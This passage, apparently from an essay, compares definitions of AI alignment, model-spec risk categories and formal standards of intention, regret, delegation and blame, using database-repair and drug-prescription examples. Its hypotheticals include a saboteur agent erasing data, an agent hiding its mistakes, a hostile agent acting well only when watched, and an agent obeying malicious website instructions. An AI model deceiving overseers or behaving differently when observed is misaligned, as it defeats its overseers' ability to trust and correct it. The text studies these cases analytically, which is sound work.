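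Dai thought the two risks were about equal. But he argued that even if Christiano was right about the risks, one more researcher might do more good working on the corruption of human values by well-motivated AIs. He said about 20 people were working full time on AI motivation and, as far as he knew, nobody was working on the other problem. Christiano said he would be happy with about ten people on motivation for each person on the other problem. So although they disagreed a lot about the size of the risks, both wanted more people working on the corruption of values.

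Dai wanted to keep "alignment" for the broad set of problems and call the narrow one "motivation". Christiano answered that most people who said "alignment" already meant something close to the narrow problem. He also asked whether the broad meaning covered making an AI better at predicting the world, since better predictions lead to better results. If it did, "alignment" would no longer be distinct from "capability", which he thought would make the word useless.

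Christiano made a similar argument against requiring that an aligned system never have a harmful subgoal, a smaller aim adopted as a step towards a larger one. Buying apples is a subgoal of pleasing H, and it's harmful if H is allergic to apples. He argued that a system would need perfect empirical knowledge to avoid every harmful subgoal. No system has that, so no system would be aligned on this stricter definition, however good its motives were.

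### Judging the objective

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, proposed a definition in 2020 that avoids the word "trying". An agent has intent alignment if following the best possible policy, or rule for choosing an act in every situation, for the objective it seems to pursue would not involve any act that people would judge to be bad or dangerous. The agent's own mistakes don't count against it, because the test applies to an imaginary agent that pursues the same objective perfectly.

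The database agent passes if its objective was to recover the data the company wanted, because the best policy for that objective wouldn't involve misreading a log. The saboteur fails because its objective was to destroy data, and the best policy for that objective would do so. Hubinger and Christiano agree about both cases.

Hubinger's and Christiano's definitions can give different results for objectives that are harmless only when a system pursues them badly. Suppose an agent keeps a company's database running by trying to reduce the number of error messages. While the agent isn't very capable, it can do this only by fixing faults. But the best policy for reducing error messages might be to switch off error reporting, in which case the agent fails Hubinger's test before it has done anything wrong. On Christiano's definition, the result depends on why the agent cares about error messages.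 If it thinks the company wants fewer of them and would stop if it learned otherwise, then the messages are like the apples, and the agent is aligned.

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is closer to Christiano's view. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and arises specifically from problems with the system's objectives. Unintended behaviour that happens because the system lacks ability or information isn't misalignment in his sense.

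One way to apply this is to ask what the agent would have done if it had known more. Better information makes a well-motivated agent safer and a badly motivated one more dangerous. With an accurate reading of the log, the agent that was trying to help would not have run repair B, but the saboteur would have run it because it would have known that B erased everything.

### How the developers classify mistakes

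AI companies often use the word "misalignment" more loosely. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior". A system can behave in such ways even when it is trying to do what its operator wants, so this use of the word could cover honest mistakes too.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists "misaligned goals" and "execution errors" as separate risks (OpenAI, 2025). Misaligned goals include some that come from misunderstanding the task, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Mowshowitz's commentary on an earlier version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, explains that execution errors covered only cases in which the model understood the task but made a mistake carrying it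 out.

This is close to the de re reading that Christiano rejected. The assistant that deleted the files may have been doing its best to please the user, but its goal was misaligned because it wasn't what the user actually wanted. By the same reasoning, the goal of buying apples was also misaligned.

OpenAI has since dropped the distinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the version of October 29, 2026 with the one before it and finds a new list of risks: manipulation by third parties, failures originating with GPT, and harmful instructions from users or developers. The same mistakes now seem to fall into different groups:

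| Mistake | Christiano | Model Spec, October 2025 | Model Spec, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the user's files after misunderstanding a request | Can be aligned | Misaligned goal | Failure originating with GPT |
| Obeys malicious instructions hidden in a website, thinking that the user would want this | Can be aligned | Misaligned goal | Third-party manipulation |
| Understands the task but mistypes a command | Can be aligned | Execution error | Failure originating with GPT |

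Mowshowitz would have separated misaligned goals from execution errors, and that seems right. A model that mistypes a command now falls in the same group as one whose goal is to destroy the data, although the two need completely different fixes.

### Which standard the Model Spec applies

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts "faithfulness to human intent" first among the new version's five main values. OpenAI doesn't apply one standard throughout, though that value sounds like Christiano's definition.

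The standard for harm is mostly evidence-relative. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that minimising harm partly means accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of a model's actions. A consequence can be foreseeable even if the model didn't foresee it, so a model falls short if it misreads a clear warning, but not if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

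OpenAI limits how far GPT may act on its own beliefs about what users want. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, gives an example. A user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, rather than order the cake immediately or refuse. Christiano's assistant might skip the question if it were confident enough about the answer.

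In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns that a model that decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse." If GPT thinks that a user will regret sending an angry email, it can point this out, but it mustn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. Acting on the prediction would be wrong even if the prediction were correct.

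The rule on side effects departs furthest from the belief-relative standard. GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when there are signs that it is in a simulation or a test. Suppose that a command would restore a database but also wipe another team's files. If the files are real, the result is worth −1000, and if the whole thing is a test, it's worth 100. A slower repair is worth 80 either way. An agent that is 99% sure it's in a test would score the command at:

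0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−1000) = 89

By its own credences, the agent ought to run the command, but under OpenAI's rule it has to score the command at −1000 and use the slower repair. The rule would be a sensible precaution even if the agent's confidence were justified, because OpenAI, according to 日本時事新聞, wants models to behave the same way in tests as in real use so that it can measure their safety. Mowshowitz wonders why the rule mentions only side effects, since an agent that assumes those are real should presumably assume the direct effects are real too.

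OpenAI also tries to make mistakes less harmful. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the Spec has included a principle since September 2025 that models should prefer reversible approaches and minimise irreversible actions. An agent that follows this principle would copy the database before trying repair B, so it could be badly wrong about B without losing anything.

### Claude's constitution

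*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Even with this emphasis, the constitution judges Claude by other standards as well as by motive, which would be Christiano's main standard.

Claude usually can't check who is writing to it or whether they are telling the truth. The constitution advises it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the reply that would be best as a general policy. This standard is evidence-relative. If a nurse and someone pretending to be a nurse send identical questions about a drug, Claude has the same evidence about both, so the same reply is right for both, even though one of them is lying.

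When Claude makes an honest mistake, Askell and colleagues want it to care about the consequences, take ownership and learn from it, without excessive anxiety. They also hope Claude can find flaws in itself without giving up its deeper values. This fits Christiano's distinction between error and motive, though Claude still has to answer for mistakes it made while meaning well. Most of us would want something similar from a doctor who misread a study and whose patient died as a result.

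The constitution is stricter about resisting human oversight. Claude might be confident that a forbidden action would be good, and it might be right. If its evidence also supports the action, all three standards favour it. Anthropic still doesn't want Claude to do it, because the people overseeing Claude don't have the same evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they do have. OpenAI has a similar rule that GPT shouldn't override the legitimate decisions of the people in charge, because its judgment can be wrong even when it is confident.

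The database example shows why this could be reasonable. Suppose an agent has read the log correctly and is 99% sure that repair B is safe. On its evidence, B scores 89 and repair A scores 80. The company can't see how carefully the agent read the log. It knows only that agents who report being this sure are right 90% of the time. On that evidence B scores −10, so the company should tell the agent to run A.

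## Whose probabilities appear in the formal definitions

The company and an agent that is 99% sure about repair B can agree completely about how bad losing the data would be and still favour different repairs, only because they use different probabilities. So if a definition requires an aligned AI to maximize expected utility, we also need to know whose probabilities to use. Different researchers have chosen the AI's probabilities, the user's, or those of an idealized dataset, among others.

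### Two ways to average

Let w be one way that the principal's values might be, and let w₀ be the values the principal really has. U(a, s, w) is how good act a is in state s if the principal's values are w. The AI's credences can enter the calculation in two ways:

- **True-values score:** Σ C(s) × U(a, s, w₀), summed over all states of the world.
- **Joint score:** Σ C(s, w) × U(a, s, w), summed over all combinations of a state and a set of values.

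The true-values score is the belief-relative formula from Jill's case. The joint score also includes the AI's uncertainty about what the principal wants, which fits Christiano's informal definition better.

Suppose that H prefers oranges, but the assistant is 80% confident that H prefers apples. The right fruit is worth 10 to H, the wrong fruit 2 and no fruit 0. The shop certainly has apples, and the assistant is 90% confident that it also has oranges, regardless of which fruit H prefers. Asking a question subtracts 1 from the value to H.

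| Act | True-values score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Buy apples | 2 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 |
| Go for oranges | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2) = 3.24 |
| Ask H, then shop | 9 − 1 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 8.8 |

The assistant ought to buy oranges according to the true-values score, but according to the joint score it ought to ask H, or buy apples if H can't answer.

Asking H about fruit is never worthwhile under the true-values score, because the score already uses the answer. The fact-relative standard had the same problem with Jill's blood test. An assistant can't use this score to make decisions unless it knows what H wants, but someone who does know can use it to find out where the assistant went wrong. Buying apples scores 7 less than going for oranges, and none of that loss comes from the assistant's beliefs about the shop.

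A different problem with the joint score is that it adds utilities across different versions of H. If we multiply every utility for the orange-loving H by 20, oranges are worth 200 and apples 40. This H would still make the same choices, including choices between gambles. But apples now have a joint score of 16 and oranges 37.44, so if H can't answer questions, the assistant should go for oranges instead of buying apples. What the assistant should do therefore depends on how we compare the strength of two possible people's preferences, and we can't work that out from H's behaviour.

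*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a more basic objection. Some human values may be incommensurable, with no common scale to measure them, and a rational agent may not have to maximize expected utility. The paper proposes that AI systems follow normative standards suited to their social roles instead of anyone's preferences. This would avoid both scores but still leave open what information the standard assumes. If an AI pharmacist ought to do what a good pharmacist would do, that could mean a good pharmacist with all the facts or one with only the records the AI has.

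### Shared priors and large datasets

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced what researchers now call assistance games. A human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. Both start from the same prior, a probability distribution over the possible situations and rewards, and the robot learns by watching the human. Suppose a robot that buys fruit for the human starts with a credence of 0.5 that the human prefers oranges to apples. It then sees the human pick an orange, which the human would do 90% of the time if they preferred oranges and 20% of the time otherwise. Its credence in oranges rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The optimal robot maximizes expected reward under the shared prior, so the standard is evidence-relative only because the model assumes that the robot's credences are the ones it ought to have. A real robot might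 start at 0.001 for oranges for no good reason. After seeing the human pick an orange, its credence would still be below 0.005. It would keep buying apples, which is optimal under its prior, as almost any policy is under a strange enough prior.

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) uses the distribution of actual cases instead. The paper studies AI systems that classify things, such as chest X-rays that may show pneumonia. It formally defines a system as aligned if it maximizes the human's expected utility, where the expectation is an average over an idealized, infinite dataset of X-rays and diagnoses. In the paper's example, missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the system should raise the alarm whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 1%.

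A wrong belief about frequencies counts against such a system, though one unlucky diagnosis doesn't. Suppose 3% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray have pneumonia, but the hospital's misleading records show 0.5%. A system that relies on the records will send these patients home. That is reasonable on its evidence but a mistake by Autor and colleagues' formula, because the expected loss is 0.03 × 99 = 2.97 per patient, compared with 0.97 for raising the alarm. The formula thus resembles the version of objectivism that uses objective chances.

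Autor and colleagues also found that putting the human's utilities into training can backfire. They trained one set of models to treat missed pneumonia as 99 times worse, and trained another set without that weighting and adjusted its predictions afterwards. The second method did better in every run, even on the weighted measure. Their explanation is that the weights give the system the right incentive when it chooses a diagnosis, but weaken its incentive to learn to tell the X-rays apart. A formula can therefore be the right standard for judging a system but a poor training objective.

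### Kosoy's regret

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who studies mathematical guarantees for learning algorithms, uses the user's probabilities. Kosoy proposed that the natural formal criterion for alignment is a limit on "subjective regret".

Regret, or shortfall, depends on which alternative we compare the agent with. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes the usual measure, Bayesian regret, which compares the agent with a reference agent that knows the true environment. In Jill's case, Bayesian regret is the same as the expected shortfall, so repair A has a Bayesian regret of 20 if each of the two states has probability 0.5.

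Subjective regret compares the AI with the best policy by the user's own beliefs. Let Q(s) be the user's credence in state s, and let V(π, s) be the value to the user of policy π in that state:

Subjective regret of π = max over π′ of Σ Q(s) × V(π′, s) − Σ Q(s) × V(π, s)

If the company gives each state a credence of 0.5 and the agent cannot tell B from C, no policy does better than 80. Repair A then has a subjective regret of 0.

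A policy can also depend on what the AI observes. Suppose the AI finds a log indicating which repair is safe. If the company thinks such logs are right 99% of the time, following the log scores 89, so running repair A regardless has a subjective regret of 9. If the company thinks they are right only 90% of the time, following the log scores −10, and the AI should run A even if the logs are in fact always right. So the AI can know more than its user, but it can act on that knowledge only if the user's beliefs imply that its sources are reliable enough.

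None of the three standards for Jill worked like this. What she ought to prescribe didn't depend on what John believed about the drugs.

The two kinds of regret can differ greatly. If the company is 99% confident in a log that is actually wrong, an agent that follows the log has a subjective regret of 0. But the agent erases the database, so its regret in the true environment is 100 − (−1000) = 1100.

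An agent may never find out how well it did. In an example from *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Alice lives in Dominica and donates money to protect people in Africa from malaria, but she doesn't see the result. Replacing each unseen result with its expected value leaves expected utility the same, but it can change Bayesian regret, because regret depends on what an agent that knew the true state could have achieved. In the database example, the replacement gives repair B a value of −450 in both states, and the expected utilities of the three repairs stay the same. But a reference agent that knows the true state can no longer get more than 80, so the Bayesian regret of repair A falls from 20 to 0.

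Users also change their minds, often in ways that don't follow any rule for updating beliefs. To handle this, Kosoy treated the user at each moment as a separate player in a game, and judged each of the AI's decisions by the user's beliefs and preferences at that moment. This measure involves two sets of probabilities, the user's own and the AI's prior about what the user might come to believe. It gives the AI a reason to help users form more accurate beliefs about what they value, but also a reason not to change what they value.

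### Realizability and dangerousness

A bound on regret usually depends on "realizability", which means that the AI gives the truth some probability from the start. If it gives a hypothesis no probability, it can't later learn that the hypothesis is true. For subjective regret, the AI must be able to model the user's beliefs accurately. If those beliefs are too complicated for it to model, the bound guarantees nothing. Kosoy worried about an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not powerful enough to know that it shouldn't.

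Kosoy therefore added a separate condition, a limit on "dangerousness". It compares the AI's policy with a safe baseline, such as doing nothing. Choose an event S that might happen later. After S, both policies switch to whatever is best by the user's beliefs:

Dangerousness = expected utility of the baseline until S − expected utility of the AI's policy until S

If this is zero or negative, running the AI is no worse than leaving it switched off. Suppose that S is the arrival of an engineer on Friday, who can restore everything if the damaged files are still there. Waiting costs the company 15, and testing the repairs on a copy costs 5. With a credence of 0.5 for each state, the company would get:

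| What the AI does before Friday | Expected utility | Dangerousness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 0 |
| Runs repair A | 80 | 5 |
| Tests the repairs on a copy | 95 | −10 |
| Runs repair B | −450 | 535 |

The event S is meant to catch policies that do no immediate damage but destroy later opportunities. If repair A deletes the damaged files, the database may run well on Thursday, but the engineer can no longer recover the lost hour.

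Kosoy suggested that an AI could satisfy this condition without realizability by asking the user a random sample of questions and checking whether it had predicted the answers. It would then take only actions that this record showed to be safe, and otherwise follow the baseline. But Kosoy also noted that even if the AI correctly predicts that the user would approve of an action, it can't be certain that no counterargument would change the user's mind. That seems to me a serious problem, since the user may approve only because nobody has pointed out the flaw yet.

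### Intentions in causal models

The definitions so far assess what an AI achieves or expects to achieve. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines what an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as happy with a different act that was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them, so she intends them to grow.

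The formal definition of intention uses a causal model, a diagram of variables, including the agent's decision and utility, and their effects on one another. For subjective intention, the model represents the world as the agent believes it to be.

Take the agent that is 99% confident that repair B is safe. It expects 89 from running B, and suppose that leaving the database alone is worth 0. We can test two possible intentions by adding a guarantee to the option of leaving it alone:

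- If the data would come back anyway in the state where B is safe, doing nothing is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99. The agent would no longer want to run B, so it intended to restore the data.
- If the data would be lost anyway in the state where B is unsafe, doing nothing is worth 0.01 × (−1000) = −10. The agent would still prefer B, so it didn't intend to lose the data.

The result is the same even though Repair B did erase the database. An example that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature shows this. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running him over, because in his own model of the world the pedestrian was someone else.

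Because it's hard to find an AI system's model of the world by looking inside it, Ward and colleagues also define behavioural intention, which uses a model of the world as it really is. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when we guarantee that outcome. They apply this to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so it didn't intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route.

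The behavioural definition of intention was also applied to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Because its advice changed once the ambulance was coming, the model counts under the definition as having intended to get an ambulance to the user.

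In another case, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A simple reading of the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look more suspicious. When a guarantee carries other information, a change in behaviour doesn't tell us much about the original aim.

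Ward and colleagues prove that subjective and behavioural intention coincide under two conditions. The agent must be "robustly optimal", meaning it maximizes expected utility however we change its environment, and it must switch policies only when the new one is strictly better. Without the second condition, an agent that switched at random between equally good policies might seem to intend things it didn't care about.

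Robust optimality is a demanding requirement. Suppose engineers secretly arrange for a backup to restore the data whatever the agent does. An agent that doesn't know about the backup will still run repair B, so the behavioural test fails to detect the agent's intention. A robustly optimal agent would respond correctly to the backup, which it could hardly do without knowing the facts. So the two definitions agree mainly for agents whose beliefs are already accurate, and not for the agent that misread the log.

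### A car that can't rule out a cyclist

A formal definition can also separate the subjective and objective standards without any probabilities. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) combines a logic of belief ("doxastic") with a logic of duty ("deontic"). Each norm has a weight, and the best decision is the one that minimizes the total weight of the norms it violates.

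In the main example, an emergency vehicle is coming up behind a self-driving car. One norm requires the car to move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching, and the penalty for breaking it is 1. Another forbids the car to move right if a cyclist is there, and the penalty for breaking it is 2. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but has no belief about whether a cyclist is there.

| Decision | Cost if there is a cyclist | Cost if there is no cyclist | Worst case |
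|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The objective standard uses the column that matches the facts, so if there is no cyclist, the car ought to move right. The subjective standard uses the worst case that the car's beliefs allow, so the car ought not to move right, whether or not there is a cyclist.

An agent with credences could act less cautiously. If the car's credence that a cyclist is there were 0.1, moving right would have an expected loss of 0.2, so it ought to move. Engesser and Ciabattoni use the worst case because they think there is no good reason to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. This is fair when the car has no evidence about how likely a cyclist is, but good sensors usually provide some, and a rule that ignores all probabilities would keep the car from moving in almost every case where it couldn't completely rule out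 a cyclist.

The objective and subjective standards provably agree if a problem is "local" and "truthful" and every available decision is consistent with the facts and the norms. A problem is local if the conditions of the norms refer only to the agent's own beliefs, and the agent knows its own view about whether each norm applies to it. A problem is truthful if all the agent's beliefs about things outside its control are correct, even if it has no belief about some of them.

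Engesser and Ciabattoni rewrite the norms to make the car's problem local. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and doesn't consider a cyclist possible. It must not move right if it considers a cyclist possible. Each norm now has a weight of 1. Because the car considers a cyclist possible, moving right violates a norm with weight 1 and not moving violates none. This holds by both standards, even if there is no cyclist.

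This is a good way to write rules that a machine can follow, but it doesn't resolve the original disagreement. The ambulance is still stuck behind a car that could safely have moved. And if the car is wrongly certain that there is no cyclist, moves right and hits one, it breaks neither of the rewritten norms, even by the objective count. The norms now concern what the car believes about cyclists, so even the "objective" standard depends on those beliefs and not on the most important fact, which is whether a cyclist is there.

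### When to delegate

A company may care less about whether an agent is aligned than about whether to let it decide. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a decision for the principal, who is uncertain about the world and about the agent's beliefs and values. She delegates if, by her own probabilities, she expects a better result from doing so.

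In a simple example, the principal thinks two states are equally likely and has to bet on one of them, winning 1 or losing 1. She expects to get 0 if she chooses the bet herself. The agent shares her values, and she knows it will assign the actual state a probability of 0.8 or 0.9. It will therefore always choose the winning bet, so she expects to get 1 by delegating.

Delegating every possible decision requires much more. If the agent shares the principal's values, she should do this only if she "totally trusts" it, a condition from earlier work by Kevin Dorst and colleagues. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t too. The company doesn't totally trust the database agent. The agent expects 89 from repair B, but the company knows that such agents are right only 90% of the time, so the company itself expects −10.

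The test is even stricter when the agent's values differ from the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal who would delegate every decision in a sufficiently rich set to the agent must agree with its preferences once she learns its beliefs and values, a condition close to perfect alignment.

Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify. Suppose the principal will be able to buy, at some price, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. She thinks the chance of rain is 0.5. The agent shares her values and will give rain a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4. She knows the agent is underconfident, and that it will certainly rain if the agent says 0.6 and certainly won't if the agent says 0.4. At a price of 0.5, she expects to gain nothing by choosing for herself, but the agent will buy only when it's going to rain, so delegating is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At every other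 price, delegating is at least as good as choosing for herself. She and the agent would still disagree about some bets, though. For example, if the agent says 0.6 and the ticket costs 0.9, she would want to buy it and the agent would refuse.

The same company could sensibly let the agent choose a repair when mistakes do little harm. If the wrong repair lost only 50, an agent that was right 90% of the time would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, more than the 80 from repair A. The agent doesn't need to be perfectly loyal either. One that always found the safe repair but wasted 5 on its own goals would be worth 95, while a completely loyal agent that couldn't tell B from C would be worth only 80.

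A capable agent may also face different problems from the ones its principal would face. Herrmann and colleagues call this its reach. An agent that can negotiate thousands of contracts at once might make each decision well and still get a company into situations the company would never have risked by itself. So the principal has to compare two sets of likely problems as well as two ways of solving them. The theorems assume that both parties maximize expected utility, which Herrmann and colleagues admit is rarely true, particularly of neural networks. They expect the problem to be harder for systems we understand less well.

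### Degrees of blame

Ward and colleagues based their definition of intention on earlier work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, but objected to part of it. Suppose an algorithm recommends videos to increase watch time, and the best result for it is that a user falls asleep with the app running. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends this result even though it can't make the user fall asleep.

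Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also defined blameworthiness, and this part of their work makes the choice of probabilities explicit. They measure blame relative to an "epistemic state", which consists of a probability distribution over causal models and a utility function. An agent that did a instead of a′ is blameworthy for a bad outcome to the extent that a made the outcome more likely:

Blame relative to a′ = max(0, Pr(outcome | a) − Pr(outcome | a′)) × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

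The extra cost is zero if a′ would have cost no more than a. N is a large number, and the larger it is, the less cost excuses the agent. It makes sense for cost to reduce blame, because we wouldn't blame someone much for failing to prevent a small accident if they could only have done so by cutting off their own leg. The overall degree of blame is the highest value for any alternative.

Suppose the agent ran repair B and erased the database. Repair A was certain to avoid this, at an extra cost of 20 for the lost hour. With N = 1000, the cost reduces the blame by only 2%. The choice of epistemic state matters far more:

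| Epistemic state | Chance that B erases the data | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 0.01 | 0.0098 |
| What the log supported | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| All the facts | 1 | 1 |

Given all the facts, repair C is the best alternative because it avoids the loss at no extra cost. The definition can be applied with any of these states, so whoever assigns the blame has to choose one. The agent's own credences are a natural choice for judging whether it knowingly took a risk. If we think it should have read the log more carefully, we should use the credences it would have had after doing so, and it then deserves 50 times as much blame.

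The table below lists the probabilities in each definition and the closest of the three standards.

| Definition | Probabilities | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| True-values score | The AI's credences about the world | Belief-relative about the world, fact-relative about values |
| Joint score | The AI's credences about the world and the principal's values | Belief-relative about both |
| Assistance game | A prior that the human and the robot share | Evidence-relative by assumption |
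| Alignment in Autor and colleagues | Frequencies in an idealized dataset | Fact-relative about frequencies, but not about single cases |
| Bayesian regret | A prior over environments | Evidence-relative or belief-relative, compared with an agent that has the facts |
| Kosoy's subjective regret and dangerousness | The user's beliefs | None: relative to the principal's beliefs |
| Subjective intention in Ward and colleagues | The agent's own causal model | Belief-relative |
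| Behavioural intention in Ward and colleagues | A model of the actual environment | Fact-relative |
| Subjective optimum in Engesser and Ciabattoni | None: the worst case that the agent's beliefs allow | Belief-relative |
| Objective optimum in Engesser and Ciabattoni | None: the actual state | Fact-relative |
| Delegation in Herrmann and colleagues | The principal's beliefs about the world and the agent | None: relative to the principal's beliefs |
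| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness | Whichever epistemic state we choose | Any of the three |

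## How each standard classifies lucky and unlucky outcomes

When a sensible decision ends in disaster or a reckless one ends well, the three standards and Christiano's definition of alignment often lead to different judgments about whether an AI system did well.

### Six prescriptions

Suppose that a hospital lets an AI agent choose John's drug, and that the hospital wants him to get better. Drug A still usually gives a partial cure worth 80, but it now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a fatal reaction. Its expected utility is therefore:

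0.999 × 80 + 0.001 × (−1000) = 78.92

As before, one of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal. In all six cases below, the evidence is evenly split on which is which, so each drug has an expected utility of −450. The last column applies Christiano's definition.

| Case | Fact-relative | Evidence-relative | Belief-relative | Trying to do what the hospital wants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
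| 1. Gives A with even credences, and a rare reaction kills John | Wrong | Right | Right | Yes |
| 2. Gives B with even credences, and B cures him | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |
| 3. Gives B with a baseless credence of 0.99 that it's the cure, and B cures him | Right | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| 4. Gives B with the same baseless credence, and B kills him | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| 5. Is hostile and gives B expecting it to kill, but B cures him | Right | Wrong | Wrong | No |
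| 6. Is hostile and gives A only because someone is watching, and A partly cures him | Wrong | Right | Right | No |

The agent that gave A and lost its patient chose well by its evidence and by its own credences, because the death doesn't change what it knew when it chose. But if John was always going to react this way, A was a very bad choice by the facts, because the real cure would have been better by 1,100. The overconfident agent that killed John with drug B also fell short by 1,100. So the fact-relative standard counts the careful choice and the reckless one as equally serious mistakes.

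The agent that gambled on B with even credences happened to pick the best drug, although by its own credences B scored −450. It meant well, since it badly wanted John to be completely cured.

The two overconfident agents made the same choice for the same reasons. Both were 99% sure that B would cure John, just above the roughly 98.1% needed for B to look better than A. At that credence, B's expected score was 89, compared with 78.92 for A. When John dies instead of recovering, only the fact-relative verdict changes. If the evidence is no better than a coin toss, agents like these will kill about half the patients they are 99% sure of curing, so the successful one deserves no more trust than the other.

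The hostile agent that cured John by accident had a credence of, say, 0.01 that B was the cure. This gives B a score of:

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−1000) = −989

Wanting John dead doesn't help the agent pass, because the formula uses the true value of his life. Someone who judged only by the facts would have to say that this would-be killer did what it ought to have done.

The hostile agent that gave A also wanted John dead, but it knew the hospital would switch it off if it killed him in front of witnesses. Its credences were even, so A had the highest score and the agent did what it ought to do in the belief-relative sense. Its choice, like Jill's, was wrong by the facts only because A is never the best drug.

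Like the agent that ran repair A to hide its mistakes, this agent passes the belief-relative test of the act but fails the test of motive. The reverse is true of the well-meaning gambler. So we have to distinguish the two tests, even though both depend on the agent's state of mind.

### What one prescription reveals

Someone who saw only the prescription and the result couldn't tell most of these agents apart. If John recovered completely on B, the agent might have been a well-meaning gambler, an overconfident agent or a failed killer. If he got somewhat better on A, it might have been a careful agent or a hostile one that knew someone was watching.

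A reliable report of the agent's credences would distinguish the three agents that cured John with B, because their credences that B was the cure were 0.5, 0.99 and 0.01. It wouldn't distinguish the careful agent from the hostile one in the drug A case, because they have the same credences.

More observations of the same kind don't help either. Suppose 1 in 100 agents is hostile, and every agent gives A when someone is watching. After a thousand supervised prescriptions of A, the chance that the agent is hostile is still 1 in 100, because a hostile agent was just as likely as any other to produce that record. The hospital might learn more from a single prescription that the agent thought nobody would check.

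### Moral luck

Most of us would react very differently to the overconfident agent that killed John and the one that cured him, although they differ only in things outside their control. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck" for cases like this in 1976. He expected it to sound like a contradiction, because many people think morality is immune to luck. Thomas Nagel's reply, also titled "Moral Luck" and published in 1979, set out the problem in the form philosophers usually discuss.

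The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes the problem of moral luck as a conflict between a principle and our everyday judgments. According to the Control Principle, we can morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors they control. But suppose two drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and both cars' brakes fail. One car hits a child in the road, but no child is in the other car's path. Many people would put more blame on the driver who hit the child, though neither driver controlled where the child was.

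Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck:

- **Resultant luck** is luck in how things turn out. It accounts for the whole difference between the two overconfident agents.
- **Circumstantial luck** is luck in the situations that someone faces. Some people who collaborated with the Nazis might have led exemplary lives if their employers had sent them to Argentina in 1929. The hostile agent that gave drug A did no harm because someone happened to be watching.
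- **Constitutive luck** is luck in one's character and dispositions. People don't choose to be timid, and an AI agent doesn't choose the training that made it overconfident.
- **Causal luck** is luck in the earlier events that determine what someone does, which is essentially the problem of free will.

If people aren't responsible for anything that depends on any of these kinds of luck, it's hard to see what they could be responsible for. Nagel thought that the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point", and that in a sense the problem has no solution.

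The dispute over results is mainly about blame, so it is partly independent of the dispute over what makes an act right. An objectivist like Moore, who thought a blameless accident could make an act wrong, can accept the Control Principle as a principle about blame. Someone who judges acts by the evidence could reject the principle and say that the two overconfident agents acted equally wrongly but the one whose patient died deserves more blame.

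Adam Smith thought praise and blame must ultimately belong to the intention behind an act. Zimmerman defends a similar view by separating the scope of responsibility from its degree. He thinks a successful murderer is responsible for more things than a shooter whose bullet misses because the target trips, since the murderer is also responsible for a death, but that both are equally blameworthy.

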